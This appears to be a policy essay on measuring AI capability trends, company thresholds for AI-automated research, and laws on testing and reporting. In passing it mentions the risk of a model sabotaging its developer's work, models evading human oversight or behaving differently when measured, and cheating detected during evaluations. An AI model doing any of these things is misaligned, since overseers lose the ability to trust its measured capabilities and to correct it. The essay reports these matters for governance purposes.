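| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | "Critical": a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | "High": the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. "Critical": a superhuman research agent |
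| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | AI use substantially accelerates progress, for example twofold, compared with 2020 to 2024 | A model that can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out further conditions for Anthropic's pace threshold. Anthropic compares the current pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic can also declare the threshold met if it expects a doubling but has not yet observed one.

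The companies accept different kinds of evidence. Anthropic has used benchmark trends, staff surveys and internal monitoring. OpenAI combines automated tests with closer investigation by experts. Its recent staff survey used a comparison with a mid-career engineer, which resembles its "High" level. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with alert levels set below the critical level, so it has time to respond.

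At all three companies, insiders make the decision. OpenAI's internal safety group advises the company's leadership, and Google's internal councils approve its response plans. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Another replied that the two officers would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold. That arrangement doesn't remove the incentive, because approving the report allows the release.

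According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

None of these thresholds is stated in hours. Anthropic once used a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, which is closer to METR's scale, and GPT-5's time horizon was already within that range in August 2025. To use METR's trend today, a company has to decide for itself what time horizon corresponds to its threshold.

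### How much warning a trend gives

Once a company has chosen such a horizon, it can estimate when models will reach it:

$$\text{warning time} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{threshold}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Suppose the threshold is 167 hours, a month of human work, and the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower limit for the early Claude Mythos Preview. The threshold is 10.4 times the current horizon, or 3.38 doublings away. The warning time is about 300 days if horizons double every 89 days, 370 days if they double every 3.6 months, and 665 days if they double every 196 days.

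The current horizon is uncertain too. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview gives these warning times in days:

| Doubling time | Horizon of 8.5 hours | Horizon of 16 hours | Horizon of 55 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 382 | 301 | 143 |
| 3.6 months | 471 | 371 | 176 |
| 196 days | 842 | 663 | 314 |

An error in the doubling time matters more when the threshold is further away, because it applies to every doubling still to come. An error in the current horizon shifts the forecast date by the same number of days however far away the threshold is. At 3.6 months per doubling, if the true horizon is twice the measured one, the threshold arrives 110 days earlier than forecast.

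The expected warning time also depends on how reliably a model must succeed before a company considers it dangerous. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, so a company whose threshold was an 80% success rate on month-long tasks would expect about 590 days of warning instead of 371.

#### Subtracting the delays

The warning time starts when the developer has the model, but outsiders learn of the result later. METR's result for the early Mythos Preview was about two months old when it was published, and Anthropic's Model 2 was still unreleased at least three months after its training ended.

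If these delays add up to 150 days, the central estimate of 371 days leaves 221 days. If the horizon is instead 55 hours, the top of the confidence interval, only 26 days remain. If horizons also double every 89 days, the company's best internal model reaches the threshold a week before the public sees the warning.

Whether 221 days is enough depends on the safeguard. On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October, which was almost three months ahead of target but still 229 days after the start. A company that began the same project on reading the public result would finish about a week too late,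 even if the central estimate were exactly right.

#### Choosing a safety margin

The company therefore needs to start work at a horizon well below the threshold. If the safeguards take *L* days to build, the result is *d* days old and horizons double every *D* days, it should start when the published horizon reaches

$$\text{starting horizon} = \frac{\text{threshold}}{2^{(L+d)/D}}$$

With *L* = 229, *d* = 150 and *D* = 110, the starting horizon is about 15 hours, with no allowance for measurement error. On version 1.1 of METR's suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate. Also dividing by 2.3, to allow for an error of that size, gives a starting horizon of 6.6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already well above 6.6 hours in February 2026.

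To be ready for models that can do a month of work, the company would therefore have to start preparing when models could do less than a day's work. If the doubling time were actually 196 days, that would be about two and a half years before models reached the threshold, so starting that early could be expensive.

Less frequent testing requires a larger margin. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its assessments from three months to six, after completing one round three days late. It argued that the extra time would prevent rushed, lower-quality tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months but 3.2-fold in six.

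Anthropic's first policy included a margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer", meant to let tests give warning before further scaling produced a dangerous model. After a year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The calculation above has the same problem, because it assumes that the trend will continue and that 167 hours is the right threshold.

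### The dispute over Anthropic's twofold threshold

In October 2024, Anthropic had a single threshold for AI research. A model could reach it either by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling. In March 2025, the company split these into separate levels.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work.

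Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new wording referred to compressing two years of AI progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one year. This could mean doubling either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace. The distinction matters because researchers' productivity can rise far more than the company's pace of progress.

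The February risk report relied partly on a staff survey. In its review, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic had privately shown METR further evidence, including results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but the published evidence was not enough to support that conclusion, and METR relied partly on its own evaluations of the model.

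#### From "less than 2" to "met"

Anthropic's published position then changed within a few months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Leading indicators suggest an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times |
| 2 November | Amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
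| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | The company has met it |

In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 acceleration, though it considered AI a key reason the faster trends had continued. METR's calculation from the private version gave 1.97, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

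No available measurement can distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic must act depends on the burden of proof. It must act if the rule requires action unless it is confident that the acceleration is below 2, but not if the rule requires action only when it is confident that the acceleration is above 2. Assuming the interval stays equally wide in proportion to the estimate, the first rule would trigger at an estimate of about 1.4 and the second at about 2.5, so the choice of rule matters far more than the gap between 1.97 and 2.

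METR published its assessment on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company already seemed to have crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

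Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in the second amendment that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". This doesn't contradict the Mythos 5.2 system card, which covers only one model. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

It makes sense to base the decision on expected progress, because a company that waits to observe two years of progress in one needs about a year of results, and at METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow tenfold in a year. Anthropic's prospectus shows that this delay is a real problem. In the October version, the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. In the version of 2 November, it added that this had already happened.

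The drawback is that outsiders can't check an expectation they haven't seen. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report. The prospectus does not name the models Anthropic has in mind or give the size or timing of the acceleration it expects from them.

#### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic's policy for this situation includes plans to record all critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. The company also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend). On 10 November, however, it said only that it was evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports.

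On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

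These steps fit the plans in the policy. Amodei described them as a voluntary move to a higher standard and said no security incident had prompted them, so it is unclear how much the threshold contributed. The delay of at least six weeks is commercially substantial, since Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it is short compared with the 229 days Anthropic needed for its red-teaming system.

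### Whether a measurement should trigger action

A company that loses money when a score crosses a threshold has a reason to keep the score down. It could do this without falsifying anything, by putting less work into elicitation or choosing a scaffold that suits the model badly. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, and nothing suggests that the omission was deliberate. But a company has little incentive to look for such mistakes if correcting them would raise a score it wants to keep low.

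A company can also have an incentive to report that it has met the threshold. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, AI that improves AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Meeting the threshold may therefore be good news for investors. Outside testing helps counter both incentives, provided the evaluator can publish without the company's approval.

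A company can also change the threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's old automation threshold was a model that could do the work of one entry-level researcher, whereas the current one is a model that could replace the whole research staff. Anthropic made the change soon after admitting that it could hardly rule out that its models had reached the old threshold. Critics could reasonably object that it raised the threshold just as its models were approaching it. But the current policy also covers acceleration before full automation, the danger that METR said the February report had missed. The revision was also public, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on changes to the research threshold.

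The first version of a new measure is likely to have faults, so the company should not keep the original threshold forever. When it revises the threshold, it could report its results under both the old and new wording for a year, much as METR tested some models on both of its task suites. Readers could then see whether the revision changed the outcome.

The strongest argument for precommitment is that companies find it hardest to decide well when the threshold is near. By then the company has spent heavily on the model, its competitors are close behind, and the evidence is nearly always uncertain enough to justify waiting for another result. Anthropic's published threshold made its judgement easier to challenge. METR could calculate 1.97 from the private figures and compare it with a number the company had chosen earlier, without which "less than a factor of 2" would have meant little.

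Anthropic had defined what counted as a doubling, but its plans did not settle what would happen after it declared one. In April, it made explicit that it is free to pause development even when the policy does not require it, but this does not oblige it to pause. The policy also separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. This is understandable if a pause would hand the lead to a less careful competitor, but it means that crossing the threshold does not by itself stop development.

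A trigger can come too early or too late, which is a good reason not to attach the same response to every trigger. Starting security work too early uses money and staff time sooner than necessary, but the work will probably be useful later. Starting too late could allow someone to steal a model's weights, which the company can't undo. A long halt to training is expensive if the alarm is false, and several false alarms would make staff less willing to act on a real one. An automatic rule is therefore easier to defend for preparation than for halting development.

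Such a rule could start the preparations as soon as the upper end of the confidence interval reaches the threshold. The company could call them off only if an outside reviewer with access to the evidence agreed. A halt would need stronger evidence, such as direct tests of what the model can do and whether the safeguards work.

Preparation could also be timed using measures that change before benchmark scores do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to Rodriguez, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work end to end early in 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data suggests that Claude would lead the company's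 research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. A forecast based on a few months of one company's figures is too weak to justify a halt. But if it is roughly right, work on a safeguard that takes 229 days to build would have to start before the end of 2026 for the safeguard to be ready by mid-2027.

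## Laws and agreements on testing and reporting

Company policies such as Anthropic's leave each developer to decide what to measure and how much to publish. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest developers to assess their models for severe risks and report what they find. None of these laws requires developers to run the same tests, so nobody can yet combine their reports to show a trend.

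### What developers must already do

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details, and developers can sign it to show that they comply. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It places the most duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

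| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, in most cases with independent outside evaluators | The developer, which must say how far outsiders took part |
| How often | Before release, with an updated report at least every six months for the most capable models | At each new release; a summary on internal use every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule |
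| Common methods | None, though methods must be state of the art | None |
| Unreleased models | Covered while a developer prepares them for release; purely internal models are largely exempt | Covered if the developer uses them internally |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk | The developer's safety framework and a report at release, with redactions |
| What officials see | The full report | The summaries on internal use |

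New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Since its amendment in 2026, it closely follows California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

Two companies could obey all of these rules and still publish results that can't be compared. For example, one might report a time horizon while the other reports its agents' success rate on internal research tasks. If the second company replaced its tasks with harder ones a year later, readers also couldn't tell from its success rates how much its models had improved.

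For risks that companies divide into tiers, the Code requires them to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. Companies could base this estimate on a trend in time horizons, but they define the tiers themselves.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it gave every developer's models the same tests each year, the results would be comparable across developers and over time. But the Act grants this power for checking compliance and investigating systemic risks, so routine measurement would be an unusual use.

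The United States has no equivalent federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed it, but according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also argues that one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. Even if all six companies comply, an auditor who checks one company's controls learns little about how fast its models are improving compared with those of the others.

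### Who would do the testing

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes American AI legislation as largely stalled, but thinks this may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the Frontier Act, a bill already before Congress, would require audits and assessments that depend on a developer's revenue and resources. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to carry them out, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

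California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm from its model. AB 1405, from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state.

Licensing several assessors could make developers harder to compare. If each assessor uses its own tasks and scaffold, a difference between two developers' results may come from the assessors' methods. Developers who can choose their assessor would also be tempted to pick the most lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

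A government tester needs enough staff, however. The institute was commenting on a proposal to require that CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release under that proposal, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If five developers each released a major model every two months and each evaluation took one team six weeks, the 30 models a year would need 180 weeks of work, or about three and a half teams working all year. With two teams, more than 40% of the models would go untested. The gaps would be most common when several companies released models at once, which is when the data would be most useful for tracking a trend.

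### How governments use the results

Britain has the most developed official series of AI tests. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists public understanding and a shared body of evidence for government, industry and researchers among its purposes. The government uses the findings in policy decisions and in its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other countries. The institute tests models before and after release, and its results help companies strengthen their safeguards and decide whether to release a model. The factsheet gives no score at which the government would have to act.

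According to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), the European Commission has quietly hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight. METR, a nonprofit, also partners with the UK institute and belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency NIST. Its work with several governments may make their methods more similar. But a mistake in METR's approach could then affect several official assessments, and the agreement between those assessments would look like independent confirmation.

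Governments have also tested models together. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025, institutes from several countries ran a joint exercise on testing agents, mainly to learn about testing methods. Such exercises are valuable for a long series of tests because they can show how much a score depends on the laboratory that measured it.

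The International AI Safety Report presents results like these to policymakers in many countries. According to The Irish Times, its second edition found that experts disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI. Some consider outcomes as severe as human extinction plausible, while others reject such outcomes as implausible. Measuring time horizons can't settle this disagreement, because people can accept the same trend and still differ about what a highly capable agent would do.

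In September 2026, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline covers incidents that have already happened, so by itself it doesn't let either country measure the other's models. Outsiders can test Chinese models that anyone may download, but not those that Chinese companies keep private. An agreement to limit AI progress would require a measurement that both countries trusted.

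### Reporting how much AI speeds up AI research

In March 2025, METR's *AI action plan comment* advised the US government to measure how far leading developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI. It also suggested preparing to require reports on training runs and deployments above a certain scale. METR now has a separate proposal on its website for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, with the long-term aim of a public assessment of the near-term risk across the industry.

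According to PulseAugur's machine-generated summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR argues that disclosure is needed because current practice is insufficient to identify potential risks, including those from models that companies use only internally. Information too sensitive for the public could go to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR concedes that a duty to disclose might encourage developers to avoid discovering risks. A duty to run specified tests would be harder to evade in this way than a duty to report whatever the company finds.

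Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic for METR in 2026, wants companies to disclose their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI development. Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) reports that he fears a company could go through an "intelligence explosion" without the public ever knowing.

OpenAI says AI companies should be required to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. It divides its own figures into three groups: inputs to research, such as coding agents; the research process, including what people still do themselves; and the resulting improvement in models.

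Outsiders could interpret any one of them more easily if they had all three. Suppose a company doubles its use of agents in six months while its models keep improving at the same rate. The agents may be replacing human work without speeding up the company, or the company may be wasting them. If the models also improve faster, AI becomes a more plausible cause of the speedup, though a larger training run could produce the same pattern. But a law that required "indicators" without specifying how to calculate them would let companies change their methods between reports, as OpenAI did in 2026.

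### Perplexity as a common limit

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity as a shared measure and eventually to base limits on it. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he publishes the log-perplexity of the company's models, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be.

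He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, measured by perplexity and other metrics. None of them would exceed it until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit. This approach has two advantages: perplexity may keep falling smoothly after models have outgrown every existing task suite, and nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous ability to test for.

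Pachocki concedes the problems with later training and differing test texts, and adds that perplexity has an unknown floor because some text is impossible to predict with certainty. A higher floor means a given drop represents more progress. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a quarter if it is 0.4.

The problem of different texts may be solvable. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's evaluation data, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, which may resemble its own models' training data more than Microsoft's. An official version would need a neutral text that no developer had trained on, and someone would have to replace it regularly with new text of the same difficulty.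 Zvi reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Perplexity could supplement tests of agency, but it can't replace them. A sudden fall in perplexity would be a warning that stronger agents might follow once the company had finished training the model.

### Amodei's proposal

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks including loss of control and automated research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. He went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements, which would apply only to frontier companies:

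- Each company would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
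- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.
- The government could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The first element would fill an important gap because the duty would begin when training does, whereas under current rules much of what the public learns comes at release. It would still produce a series of risk assessments rather than measurements, unless the mandatory tests in the second element were the same for every developer.

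The last two elements depend on measurement. To enforce the waiting period, an agency has to decide whether a model is "significantly" more capable than the one before. If that meant a doubled time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6 would have qualified relative to GPT-5.2 on METR's central estimate, but the confidence interval also included no improvement. The essay proposes no specific capability thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes.

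Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the first three elements but would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks that, given the state of the science, a government deciding whether to block a model cannot avoid disputed judgement calls. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but a fixed amount can train a more capable model each year. If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a company under an unchanged cap can train a model that would have needed three times the cap the year before. A METR staff member, speaking personally, made a similar point in favour of perplexity, which reflects gains in both efficiency and computing power.

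Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also modelled the waiting period. They estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout. Both estimates are very uncertain, and for the first they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

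Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that other critics want a permanent ban on superintelligent systems. A ban would also require measurement, since officials would have to recognise a forbidden system before a company finished building it.

### The comparison with carbon dioxide

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has compared measuring AI with keeping the record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Charles Keeling began that record in 1958 on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa. The concentration has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420, and the record gave people who disagreed about climate policy a common set of facts.

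The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record was useful because scientists maintained it for decades with compatible methods. Laboratories calibrate their instruments against shared samples of gas, so readings from different countries are comparable. When an eruption cut off the observatory in 2022, scientists temporarily moved the measurements to the neighbouring volcano Maunakea. A series of AI tests needs similar arrangements for when a scaffold breaks or a model becomes unavailable.

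An official series for AI would be harder to maintain than the carbon dioxide record from Hawaii. Carbon dioxide is measured in parts per million, a physical unit that doesn't go out of date as test tasks do, and the gas doesn't change its behaviour when measured, as a model might. Companies can also withhold their models, so an official series would need a legal right of access as well as good instruments.

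### Objections to publishing the results

An official public ranking could encourage companies to race by adding to the prestige of being first. The Indian Express writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the upward trend.

A government ranking of models would probably add little to the competition between developers, because companies already advertise their own benchmark scores and customers already reward capable models. Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. He says that when new recruits chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, he tells them to inform the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier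 Essay*, is more critical because he thinks Anthropic's strategy also pushes others to race towards superintelligence.

A regulator could reduce the incentive to compete for first place by publishing only the best result across all companies and giving officials each company's results. The public would still see how fast the frontier was moving, but could not check whether one company was pulling away from the others. Publishing company results after a delay of some months might be a better compromise, since companies would gain little from advertising an old first place.

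Secrecy is a harder problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment frustrated critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *total research transparency would be nice*, criticizes the requirement that evaluators justify in advance every piece of information they want to share. It favors full transparency, which would make the rules much simpler to work out and enforce.

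Companies have secrets worth protecting, but tracking a trend requires disclosing fewer of them than explaining it. A score reveals how capable a model is without giving the reasons for its improvement, which may reveal how to build one. OpenAI decided that publishing its perplexity results was worth giving competitors a clearer picture of its position, which suggests that the harm from disclosing scores is tolerable. Disclosure can also help competitors with safety. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that a developer that learns of a new capability or risk elsewhere can update its own safety policies.

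Some test results are dangerous to publish in full. An attacker could learn from a detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon, so testers should publish the success rates and keep the tasks and answers private, as the UK institute does with its riskiest tasks. Attackers can still use the success rates to choose a model. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

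The most serious objection is that a law could lock in a weak measure. If a legislature had adopted SWE-bench Verified in 2025, developers would now be legally required to report scores on a benchmark that OpenAI considers useless for measuring coding ability, and they would have had a reason to train for it. A law can avoid this by leaving the choice of tests to an agency. Existing laws offer precedents for such flexibility. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold without a new act, and SB 53 requires a yearly review of whether its definitions are still suitable.

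However, frequent changes to the tests would make the trend impossible to measure. The rules would have to require the agency to run the old and new tests side by side, on models of very different ability, whenever it replaced a test.

### What a reporting duty would have to specify

A usable law would first have to define which models it covers and when its requirements apply. The best trigger is the start of wide internal use, because a company can postpone a public release for months. The report should give the date that wide internal use began and the date training ended.

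Every developer would have to let an outside body run a common set of private tasks on its models. The developer could add its own tests and help adjust the scaffold within a fixed budget. If several assessors shared the work, each would have to test some of the same models, so that differences between assessors could be distinguished from differences between developers. For example, if two assessors measured time horizons of 10 and 14 hours for the same model, the gap would be about half a doubling, or two months of progress at a doubling every four months.

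Testers need access to retired models as much as to new ones, so that they can link results from successive test suites and correct past results. A law could require companies to keep retired models available for testing for, say, five years. This would cost companies little compared with training new models.

How often to test depends on the purpose. Suppose a developer's horizon doubles every four months and each measurement is typically off by half a doubling. Three tests spread over a year would give a one-standard-error range of about 3.2 to 5.2 months for the doubling time. Five quarterly tests would narrow this only to about 3.3 to 5.1 months. Quarterly testing therefore adds little precision, but it gives earlier warning.

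The published record should include the conditions of each test, the confidence interval, the rate of detected cheating and the result under each way of counting that cheating. It should also list models that the assessor could not measure, with the reason, so that a gap doesn't look like a pause in progress. A company could ask to remove details that would help competitors or attackers, but not the score or the date. An official with access to the full report would decide each request and state publicly whether the removed material affected the conclusion.
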